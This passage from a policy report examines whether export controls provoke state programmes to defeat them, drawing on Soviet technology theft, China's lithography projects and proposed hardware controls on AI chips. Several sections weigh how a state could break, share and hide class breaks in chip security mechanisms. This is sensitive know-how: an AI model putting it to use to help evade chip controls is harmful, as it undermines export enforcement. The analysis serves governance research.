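2. The commission ranked the requests and set aside money for them from a national fund.
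3. It assigned them to collectors, who included the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), at least four other Soviet agencies and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe.
4. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what came back and monitored how the industries used it.
5. The ministries evaluated the results each year, and the commission reported them to the political leadership.

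In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The commission gave the job to the KGB and the foreign trade ministry. The Soviet Union got the tester, and copying its design saved several hundred man-years of work. In another case, three ministries jointly requested the memory from a cruise missile's computer because all of them could use it, and the commission ranked the request among the most critical.

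This looks much like the pooling that the concentration view predicts. One office combined the demands of 12 industries and could call on every intelligence service in the Soviet bloc. But it divided the money among many requests. The fund held about half a billion rubles a year, or about $1.4 billion in 1980, and by the early 1980s the commission was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year. That is about $400,000 a request, or $1.2 million for each of the third or so that collectors met. Even adjusted for inflation, these sums are typical of RAND's standard state operations, or smaller ones. The Soviet leadership made the whole programme a priority but did not concentrate on any one target.

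### Whether Soviet effort followed the controls

The Soviet programme began to grow before the controls tightened. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* dates the start of its steady growth to the late 1960s. In 1970 the leadership created Directorate T, a KGB unit for collecting scientific and technical secrets. Weiss attributes this to the Soviet lag in technology, which exceeded ten years in computers and microelectronics.

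Improving relations with the West made it easier for Soviet intelligence to collect technology. Soviet specialists began visiting American firms and laboratories in 1972, and about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. In March 1974 President Nixon allowed sales of moderately more powerful computers while banning the largest and restricting the technology behind them. Directorate T had been created four years earlier. Soviet backwardness and new opportunities seem to explain its creation better than any new restriction does, although CoCom had been denying the Soviet Union some technology for two decades.

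Controls did tighten after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter cancelled several computer sales, and Western governments later added goods to CoCom's list. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review by an American expert panel, compares the two five-year plans on either side of the change. With the Pentagon's figures added, the comparison looks like this:

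| | Late 1970s, looser controls | Early 1980s, tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Requests fully met in the five-year plan | over 3,500 | over 5,000 (projected) |
| Military research projects helped each year | over 4,000 | over 5,000 |
| Share of acquired items under export control | about 70% | much the same |

The collectors were thus on course to meet over 40 per cent more requests under the tighter controls. American officials did not describe this increase as a reaction to the embargo. They reported that requests were growing by about 15 per cent a year, and took that growth as a sign of an expanding weapons industry, successful collection and rising expectations among users.

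The last row of the table is also weak evidence against provocation. If the Soviet Union had directed its extra effort at the embargo, the share of controlled items should have risen, especially since the lists had grown longer. The evidence is weak because the share is a rough Soviet estimate and presumably leaves out most documents. About 90 per cent of the 100,000 documents that arrived each year were unclassified, and most of those were open to anyone.

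Sources disagree about how often the collectors succeeded. The National Academies panel reported that they met half of all requests in 1976–80, the Pentagon put the figure at about a third a year, and Weiss gives two-thirds to three-quarters. The panel and the Pentagon may both be right if requests grew by 15 per cent a year. Twice as many would then have come in during the second five-year plan as during the first, while the number met rose by only about 43 per cent, so the share met would have fallen from 50 to about 36 per cent. Unmet requests could carry over into later years, so the counts may not be strictly comparable. But one would expect a falling share if collection became harder while demand kept growing for other reasons.

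The cleanest test is the high-grade silicon used to make chips. Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of it. After Western governments restricted the sale, Soviet buyers kept obtaining it through smugglers around the world. The control clearly caused an illegal effort that had not been necessary before, but that effort was ordinary smuggling through existing channels, which is much closer to the price view.

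The foreign trade ministry, which had many intelligence officers on its staff, ran a separate programme that supplied factories in bulk. It often hired Western traders on contract or commission. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms, including front companies of the kind that AI chip smugglers use now. The ministry's office for this trade grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. That period includes years of both looser and tighter controls, so the growth cannot show which mattered.

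The Soviet Union also had reasons to steal that did not depend on the embargo. Its planners rationed the foreign currency needed for legal purchases, as Hanson explains, so theft was attractive even when CoCom would have allowed a sale. An American intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* points to the savings from using Western designs. Documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, for instance, saved Soviet industry about five years of development. Much of the most valuable material was secret military work, which no Western company could have sold even without CoCom.

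### What the Soviet programme achieved

The programme had many individual successes, but it did not close the gap. The Pentagon thought the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years. The National Academies panel, however, found the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and not catching up, and thought reliance on outdated Western equipment might even have widened the gap. Weiss cites a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev who put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

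Secrecy was part of the problem. The panel described Soviet institutes as severely isolated from one another and from the design bureaus that used their results, so new ideas spread slowly. Under the concentration view, a state would share what it gains with everyone who needs it. The Soviet Union struggled to do this even though it had a committee for distributing stolen technology.

Pooling also left the programme exposed to a single leak. Vetrov's documents identified more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology from posts in the West, and listed what Moscow still wanted. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers, and the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed. The CIA also used the lists to plant altered products, including computer chips, that would pass inspection and fail later. Weiss, who proposed the scheme, says the Soviet Union never detected it.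 A national office for breaking chip controls would run a similar risk, since one defector could tell the manufacturer which breaks the office had found.

The planted products are also the closest example in this history of a mechanism hidden inside exported goods. Weiss expected the scheme to work even if Moscow learned of it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it collected. Suspicion can lead a state to reject goods, as China has done with some Nvidia chips, instead of spending more to master them.

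### China's lithography programme

China is a much stronger example of a state concentrating its effort. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales, and in October 2022 it imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

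China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. The state set up national investment funds for chips in 2014 and 2019, and made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan. A third fund followed in 2024. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, but these dates do not show whether the controls made China pursue it harder.

The best evidence on this question is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relied mainly on two people with knowledge of a secret project in Shenzhen. According to them, the government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes that employ thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers work there under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk. The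 project is larger than RAND's top-priority operation, so it counts as a concentrated effort.

Whether the controls caused the effort depends on whether they are dated from 2018, when American pressure on the Netherlands began, or from October 2022. Reuters described the prototype as the culmination of a six-year government initiative, which puts the start in about 2019. That year China also began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and Washington blacklisted Huawei. The effort therefore came before the 2022 controls, but the earlier pressure could have set it off.

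The 2018 date seems fairer for this technology, because that is when China began to lose the chance to buy an EUV machine. On that reading, China already wanted to be self-sufficient, and losing access to the machines gave it a strong reason to speed up this part of the plan. Western pressure probably increased the effort, though nobody can say by how much. Some of the work would have gone ahead anyway, since a country that wants to do without American suppliers eventually needs its own lithography machines.

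A second Chinese effort, to build deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, more clearly followed the October 2022 controls. Chinese chipmakers now use this older technology, and Western governments have restricted sales of the more advanced machines. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was founded ten months after the controls, in August 2023, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Both of its shareholders are state-owned. An unnamed source told Reuters that in July 2026 the company was beginning to mass-produce DUV machines after taking in teams from two other Chinese lithography companies (The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, 2026).

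The state appears to have merged separate teams once supply was at risk. But registered capital doesn't measure spending, and one of the absorbed companies was still testing its own prototype in 2025, so the teams may have joined well after 2023. The teams were also working on lithography before the merger. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

### What the Chinese effort has achieved

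The Shenzhen prototype was finished in early 2025. It fills almost a factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wants working chips by 2028. People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, which would still be earlier than many analysts had expected.

Reports from 2026 on China's progress in EUV lithography are mixed. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month, a Shanghai start-up showed a prototype light source and said 90 per cent of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the system three to five years from mass production and noted that problems with output power and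 long-term stability remained. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was similarly cautious. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, said nobody can "brute-force" this technology and pointed out that Nikon and Canon had failed at it despite their long dominance in lithography.

Export restrictions also slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips, according to Reuters' sources. So a control can provoke a national effort and still achieve what the government that imposed it wanted, at least for a time. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, and even a rival that took only ten years would lack the machines during that time.

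### Building a machine and breaking a lock

China's EUV lithography effort shows that it can concentrate its best people on one technical problem. It is weaker evidence that China would do the same to defeat a chip control, because that is a different task from building a machine.

Breaking a control takes only one flaw that can be exploited reliably, whereas building an EUV machine means getting more than 100,000 components right, including mirrors that take months to make. The National Academies panel drew a similar distinction in the Soviet case. It thought that copying a dense chip usually depended more on a country's factories than on what engineers could see in a sample, so losing a few units did little harm. But it also thought a sample could help the Soviet Union develop countermeasures. Someone breaking a chip control may need only a few samples.

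Breaking a control should therefore cost far less than building a lithography industry. ASML spent billions of euros on EUV, while the state in the earlier model spent about $300 million to break a control of moderate strength. The lower cost makes success more likely, but it also makes a national programme less necessary. A good team in one laboratory might be enough, without the state having to move thousands of engineers or merge companies.

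The rewards also differ. A working EUV machine would let China make its own advanced chips for years, whatever Washington did next. Breaking a chip control frees only the chips that smugglers obtain, and the manufacturer can redesign the next generation. ASML has no comparable remedy against a working machine in Shenzhen. One of Reuters' sources said that China wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains", but breaking chip controls would keep China dependent on American chips. A leadership that cares most about independence would probably assign its scarce engineers to the machine.

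The chip control most like the loss of EUV lithography would be an operating licence that disabled every diverted chip while Chinese chips were still much worse. Such a licence could well prompt a serious effort to defeat it, but probably a far smaller one than the lithography programme. The lithography case therefore overstates how much effort a chip control would provoke, and it may also understate that effort's chance of success.

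Recruitment may be the part of the ASML case that applies best to AI chips. Reuters' sources thought reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former employees. Recent retirees were prime targets because they had the knowledge and fewer professional ties to protect. The knowledge of people who have designed the security of AI chips would also be valuable to a foreign state, and a government that mandates a control should expect some of them to get offers.

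### Signs of a programme against chip controls

The most direct evidence would be a state programme to defeat location verification or another control on AI chips. The project Reuters described is about making chips, and Reuters reported nothing about controls on finished ones. Such a programme would be early in any case, because no mandate had taken effect by early December 2026.

A lack of public reports would not prove much either. The lithography project had been going for about six years when Reuters revealed it, and a smaller team would be easier to hide.

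Secret programmes do leave traces. The lithography project showed up in patent filings, recruitment notices offering "uncapped" salaries, approaches to ASML's staff and auctions of old equipment. Researchers could watch for similar signs here, such as recruiters contacting Nvidia's security engineers, or a state company buying up small firms that specialise in taking chips apart. They would have to start before a mandate takes effect, because only a rise above the recruitment already under way would suggest that the mandate had provoked anything.

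## Whether one break opens every chip and keeps working

A state that hires Nvidia's security engineers still has to get enough from their work to justify the expense. How much it gets depends on how many chips a break opens and how long the break keeps working. It also gets less from a break it has to hide than from one it can share with every laboratory in the country.

### What the chips have in common

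A class break needs something that is the same on every chip. The simplest case is a shared secret, like the key that Apple put into every A4 processor. Designers can avoid this by giving each chip its own key.

Unique keys help less when they protect something that every chip shares. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses an enclosure whose physical characteristics supply the chip's secret key, so opening the enclosure destroys the key. If the manufacturer encrypted the chip's firmware with that key, tampering would stop the chip from working. But all chips of one design run much the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all his chips, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

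A flaw in the firmware or circuit design is also present on every chip, whatever keys the chips hold. If an attacker can exploit it with software alone, he can repeat the attack on 100,000 chips for little more than the cost of sending out a file. If he has to open or alter each chip, he pays for labour and equipment every time.

According to Petrie and Aarne, the prospects for scaling up a physical attack depend on its success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost of each alteration. The success rate can matter more than the labour, because a failed attempt may ruin an expensive chip. Let *p* be the price of a chip, *m* the cost of working on it and *s* the chance that the work succeeds. Each working chip then costs (*p* + *m*)/*s*, so the break adds

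*c* = (*p* + *m*)/*s* − *p*

Suppose a smuggled chip costs $30,000, breaking its control costs $2,000 (an invented figure), and a failed attempt ruins the chip. With a 95 per cent success rate, the break adds about $3,700 to the cost of each working chip. At 80 per cent it adds $10,000. At 60 per cent it adds about $23,000, which is more than the $20,000 that a working chip was worth to the state in the earlier model, so the state would not attempt the break even though the work is cheap.

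This calculation applies to chips the state still has to buy. If it already holds many chips that Washington has disabled, ruining one in a failed attempt costs it nothing extra. At a 60 per cent success rate, it would pay only about $3,300 for each chip it revived. An operating licence that leaves a state holding many disabled chips therefore makes even an unreliable physical break attractive.

Some physical breaks cost so little per machine that a state could treat them as class breaks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in October 2025 academics used equipment costing under $1,000 to defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors, and through it the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Even if the equipment could be used on only one eight-GPU server, it would add less than $125 per chip, before labour.

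Intel and AMD said that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that such features are supposed to withstand physical access. He is clearly right about chip controls, because the holder always has physical access to the chip. The researchers defeated Nvidia's attestation through the server processor it relies on, so a control can fail because of a part that the chip's designer did not make. Defeating attestation would help someone misreport a chip, but the researchers did not show that they could revive a chip without a licence.

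### Three ways to build a control

Designers have proposed very different ways to make each chip a separate problem for an attacker.

CNAS (2024) sketched the simplest arrangement, a single hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. Designers can concentrate their defences on one small area, but an attacker has only one module to defeat on each chip, and a flaw in its firmware would be the same on all of them.

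Even this would improve on current chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and his colleagues write that Nvidia's GPUs have no region reserved for security, which is instead handled by a processor with broader duties. The security experts they interviewed often favoured a dedicated module because simpler parts are easier to secure.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and an extra processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through the extra processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work and, if configured to do so, enforce rules about it. When sensors detect interference with the enclosure, they trigger a response that wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable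 the AI chip. The sensors work separately from the extra processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

An attacker working on the hardware has to break into each enclosure separately, so the number of chips he gains each time depends on the enclosure's size. Petrie and Aarne note that larger enclosures are probably quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an enclosure around a whole Nvidia NVL72 rack would let an attacker reach 72 chips with one intrusion.

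Few existing products offer this kind of protection. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for equipment that guards secret keys. Nobody has publicly broken those devices. AI chips are harder to enclose because the enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think that states can likely compromise even the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate *c*, the cost of compromising each additional device. The choice between pooling and giving up largely depends on *c*.

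In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie, who also worked on flexHEG, does without a single boundary. Each of the thousands of small security blocks that he spreads across the chip works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block starts with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to whoever grants authorisation.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
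4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, raises its allowance.
5. Each authorised operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or passing on data.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. An old licence can't be reused because each new one must match a new random number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number repeats an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

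Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by the well-funded, covert non-state group mentioned earlier. His "ambitious" threat model is a state that attacks openly, which might know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography or have been involved in the chip's design or manufacture. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would fit in under 1 per cent of an H100.

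In computer security, a defender usually has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Petrie claims that his design reverses this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. Suppose an attacker succeeds in altering a block 999 times in 1,000, and any failure ruins the chip. With 1,000 blocks, the chance of ending up with a working chip is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent. With 10,000 blocks, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

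This arithmetic supports Petrie's claim unless the attacker finds a flaw in the design that all the blocks share. To guard against that, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block that rely on different cryptography, including one kind that uses none. If three kinds each had a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 1,000. Real flaws would probably be less independent, since the same engineers would have to build every kind into the same chip.

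The design also leaves a valuable secret outside the chip. In the main version, the blocks hold only a public key, which is useless to a thief. The authoriser holds the matching private key, and anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts it. This would be a class break that needed no chip laboratory, and intelligence services routinely steal secrets. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only a twentieth of the chips.

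| Design | What an attacker must defeat on each chip | Possible class break | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One security module (CNAS) | one module | a flaw in the module's firmware or circuits | related features on current chips, but no dedicated module on Nvidia's GPUs |
| Guarded enclosure (flexHEG) | an enclosure, or a share of one | a flaw in the extra processor or its rules | enclosures for small security devices |
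| Thousands of blocks (Petrie) | up to 10,000 blocks | a flaw common to all blocks, or a stolen licensing key | a design on paper |

None of the three exists as a finished control on an AI chip, and functions that stop a chip from working are the furthest from being finished. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals rather than designs that someone could build. Petrie and Aarne think a major outside project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could develop a working flexHEG that relies on a tamper-evident enclosure. Their estimate is less definite for the more demanding kind, which has to stop a state that no longer cares about being discovered, and they suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it can be built.

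Ansari expects an enclosure to be easier to harden than scattered blocks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. The blocks are more relevant to the concentration view because they would make physical attacks so laborious that a state would have little reason to organise them on a large scale. It would instead focus on a flaw in the common design or the licensing key, either of which it would need to find only once and could then share.

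### How earlier security chips fared

Tamper-resistant chips already guard bank cards, pay-television decoders and accessories for games consoles. The best-documented device is an IBM module that banks could use to protect customers' PINs. Anderson writes in *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook, that it was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at what was then the American government's highest level of tamper resistance. That made it a target, and he and his students worked hard to attack it from 2000 to 2005. IBM's later flagship model changed little beyond fixing some of the bugs they had found.

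A few academics needed years of work, but far less than a national programme, and the maker responded in a later product. Other attackers have needed less. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a highly certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX have all had failures in the feature meant to stop a device from starting with unauthorised software.

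The history of phones is encouraging for chip controls. In the early to mid-2010s, iPhone owners commonly removed Apple's restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking. By 2024, CNAS reported, publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not had a software update for several years. But a state that holds smuggled chips can also refuse updates, so an old break could keep working on them.

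These records include only the breaks that people chose to publish. A state that broke one of these devices would have kept quiet, so the devices were no harder to break than the records suggest and may have been easier. Chip companies also do little to encourage people to report flaws. Baker and colleagues found that in 2025 Nvidia had no reward programme for reported flaws, and that companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A government that valued a class break at hundreds of millions of dollars could easily outbid them.

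### Whether the manufacturer can repair the damage

A manufacturer can fix a firmware flaw with an update, if it can get the chip's holder to install it. Under the flexHEG proposal, an extra processor would block the AI chip unless the holder installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Many devices also cannot run firmware older than the version already installed, a restriction that would keep the holder from returning to the flawed version.

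Whether an update ends a break depends on which function the break defeats. If a state can fake a chip's location but the chip still needs regular updates to run, the state must install the manufacturer's fix or lose the use of the chip. If the state has disabled the update requirement, it can refuse the fix, and every chip it has already altered keeps running. The manufacturer can then protect only chips that leave the factory with the new firmware. A state with a choice would look for the second kind of break.

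Renewable licences similarly help against a break that still needs a fresh licence now and then, because the authoriser can stop issuing them to suspicious holders. They don't help if the break lets the chip run without a licence.

Forced updates can still reduce the value of a break. Suppose the state gets only the weaker kind of break, the manufacturer discovers it after a year and takes three months to write a fix, and the next compulsory update comes three months later. The break then lasts 18 months. If a diverted chip stays useful for 3.3 years and its $20,000 value is spread evenly over that time, the state gains about $9,000 per chip. For 100,000 chips, the break is worth about $900 million instead of $2 billion, and the state's best outlay in the earlier model falls from about $300 million to $220 million. The updates therefore reduce the break's value by more than half but the state's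 best outlay by only about a quarter.

Flaws in the silicon are much harder to repair. Manufacturers can't change a chip's circuits after production, and they store some start-up firmware in memory that nobody can rewrite. Baker and colleagues give an illustrative cost of $120 billion for replacing 4 million flawed H100s at $30,000 each. Nvidia is estimated to have shipped roughly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023.

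The $120 billion replacement cost would arise mainly under a treaty. If two rival states had agreed to limit their training runs and relied on their chips to report those runs, a flaw in the silicon would undermine the reports from every chip of that design, and both sides might have to replace their chips to restore confidence. In export enforcement, nobody could replace the chips that mattered, because the rival would already have them. The manufacturer could correct the next generation, and Washington could stop sales of the flawed one to risky destinations. Those steps would cost far less than $120 billion but would leave the diverted chips running.

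Petrie and Aarne also roughly estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Citing the research institute Epoch AI, they expect older chips to remain useful at the frontier of AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. In total, sound chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace flawed ones. A state with a class break in silicon could exploit it for most of that period, provided that it could get the chips.

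The ranking of the three designs partly reverses here. Petrie's blocks have their public keys wired permanently into the circuits, so no one can reprogram them. That also means the manufacturer could not switch a batch of chips to a new key if someone stole its licensing key. The extra processor in flexHEG can accept new rules and corrections, so its designers can fix more mistakes after sale. But this makes the power to approve updates worth stealing, so they want updates to require consent from several parties.

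A separate device would be cheaper to replace than an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips for location checks would take perhaps one to two years of development, and another year for production and fitting. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might tolerate a 20 per cent rise in cost if leaders strongly backed the scheme. On 4 million chips at $30,000 each, that would come to $24 billion, compared with $120 billion for new chips. A treaty partner might welcome inspection and have the device fitted, but a smuggler would refuse.

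### Who can be told about a break

The last step in the concentration view is sharing the break, which spreads the effort of finding it over more chips. But the manufacturer can repair only flaws it knows about, and each person who learns of the break might leak it.

Petrie and Aarne think secrecy limits the size of the team attacking the chips. A company cheating a domestic regulator would use only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and only a state that had openly abandoned the treaty would use thousands of technical experts. RAND's top-priority operation has a staff of 1,000, so the most concentrated effort would be the hardest to hide, and a state might delay it until it no longer needed secrecy.

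Leaks become likely quite quickly as the circle grows. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that *n* people keep the secret for *t* years is then

0.999^(*n* × *t*)

The estimated chance that a secret lasts three years is 74 per cent if 100 people know it and 5 per cent if 1,000 do. A class break that a state gave to every AI laboratory would therefore probably not stay secret for the working life of the chips.

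The independence assumption overestimates the risk of leaks in some cases and underestimates it in others. Members of an intelligence service are selected for loyalty and face severe punishment, while engineers at a commercial laboratory change jobs and talk to colleagues. A single well-placed defector can also do more damage than the average suggests, as Vetrov did to the Soviet collectors. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. They call it one of the larger known deceptions of its kind, though larger ones could have gone unexposed.

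China could use its vulnerability databases to share a break in an AI chip with several agencies without a national programme. Reviving 100,000 chips would require sharing the break with a much larger group.

If the chips were unlocked at a central site, only a few people would need to know the method. This is practical when each chip has to be broken separately, because specialists would have to handle every chip anyway. But people in every laboratory that received the chips would still know they ran without valid licences, so the manufacturer might hear that a break existed long before it learned how the break worked.

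The state could also keep the break secret and save it for a crisis. An unused break produces no suspicious chips and needs few people. It would be most valuable if Washington switched off a large number of chips at once, or if a treaty collapsed. Until then, however, the state would gain nothing from it. A firmware break could stop working at the next compulsory update, so the state would have to test it against each new version. A flaw in the silicon lasts as long as the chips remain useful.

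The kind of break also determines how useful it is in an emergency. A software method could reach every data centre in the country within days. A workshop that had to treat each chip individually, at 500 a day, would need 200 days for 100,000 chips. The state could treat them in advance, but it would then have to hide 100,000 altered chips.

Tamper evidence can expose such a stock, if someone is allowed to look. The inspectors might come from the Commerce Department, the exporter or an accredited auditing firm, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for export checks. They would not need to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips has been altered, and inspectors pick *n* at random and recognise every altered one, the chance that they find at least one is

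1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered, inspecting 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If one chip in 1,000 has been altered, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Inspectors will therefore usually miss a spy who needs only one altered chip to copy a model's weights, but they will probably catch a state that has altered thousands to evade a treaty.

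Inspectors do not always recognise tampering. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, though they doubt anyone could do this unnoticed to a large fraction of the chips in a data centre. They suggest adding cameras, which many data centres already have, and a regular "all OK" signal from each chip, so that inspectors could look into any chip that stops sending it.

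These methods work best against physical, chip-by-chip attacks, which are also the hardest for a state to scale up. A class break done entirely in software may leave no mark on the chip. The other side would have to discover it through discrepancies in electricity use or chip records, its own spies, or an insider. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers among six separate layers of checks on an agreement, and say that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. A state that shared a software break widely would make it more likely that someone involved revealed it. Confining the break to one military laboratory would probably keep it from being detected, but then most of the country's AI developers could not use it.

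## Whether states attack the mechanism or go round it

If the Chinese state breaks the controls but doesn't share the benefit with a Chinese AI developer, the developer can still smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy the ones Washington allows or make do with Chinese ones. The state has the same options, so a break can save it no more than the cheapest of them would have cost for the same computing power.

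In the earlier model, *v* was the gain from one working chip over the state's next best alternative. Let *a* be the cost of getting one chip's worth of computing by the cheapest other route, and *d* the price of a diverted chip that a control has disabled. Then, before counting the cost of applying the break,

*v* = *a* − *d*

If renting a chip's computing power costs $35,000 and a disabled chip costs $30,000, breaking the control saves $5,000 a chip, however badly the state wants the chips. Each route can also supply only a limited amount, so once a country has rented all it can, the next cheapest route sets *a* for any further chips.

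### Smuggled chips

No law yet requires exported AI chips to carry a control, so a chip that reaches China today works normally. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number smuggled there in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with new random values for the uncertain inputs. It modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips from server makers and send some of them on. The uncertain inputs include the number of front companies and the size of their orders. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese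 online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. The comparison covers only chips inside China, so it leaves out computing that Chinese companies rented abroad.

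Documented cases are far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers bundled the chips into larger contracts and routed them through uncredentialed companies. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, the two totals together come to about 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the records named.

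Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, could account for far more. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS thinks its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Commerce added it to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The import figure doesn't show how many of those chips left Southeast Asia, since a company like this could also serve Chinese customers without moving the chips.

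Smuggled chips have become expensive. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about $112,000 a chip, including the server. In 2024, CNAS reported, one smuggler handled an order of 2,400 H100s in servers for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. The October price comes from one unnamed person, but the price view predicts a rise of this size when supply tightens. American rules don't explain the whole rise, because demand for AI has surged and Beijing has also restricted imports.

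### Rented computing

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia does not need to break a location check. The chips are where their owner said they would be, so their replies to the check's timed messages would confirm the declared location. To catch this kind of use, a control would have to report who the customer is or what the chip is doing.

Renting remote access to chips is also a large route round the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

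The Commerce rule released on 16 November tries to close the remote-access gap. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country on a list that includes China, Russia and Iran. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

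The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer must get permission, and one that was doing so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, unless the buyer is American and files monthly reports.

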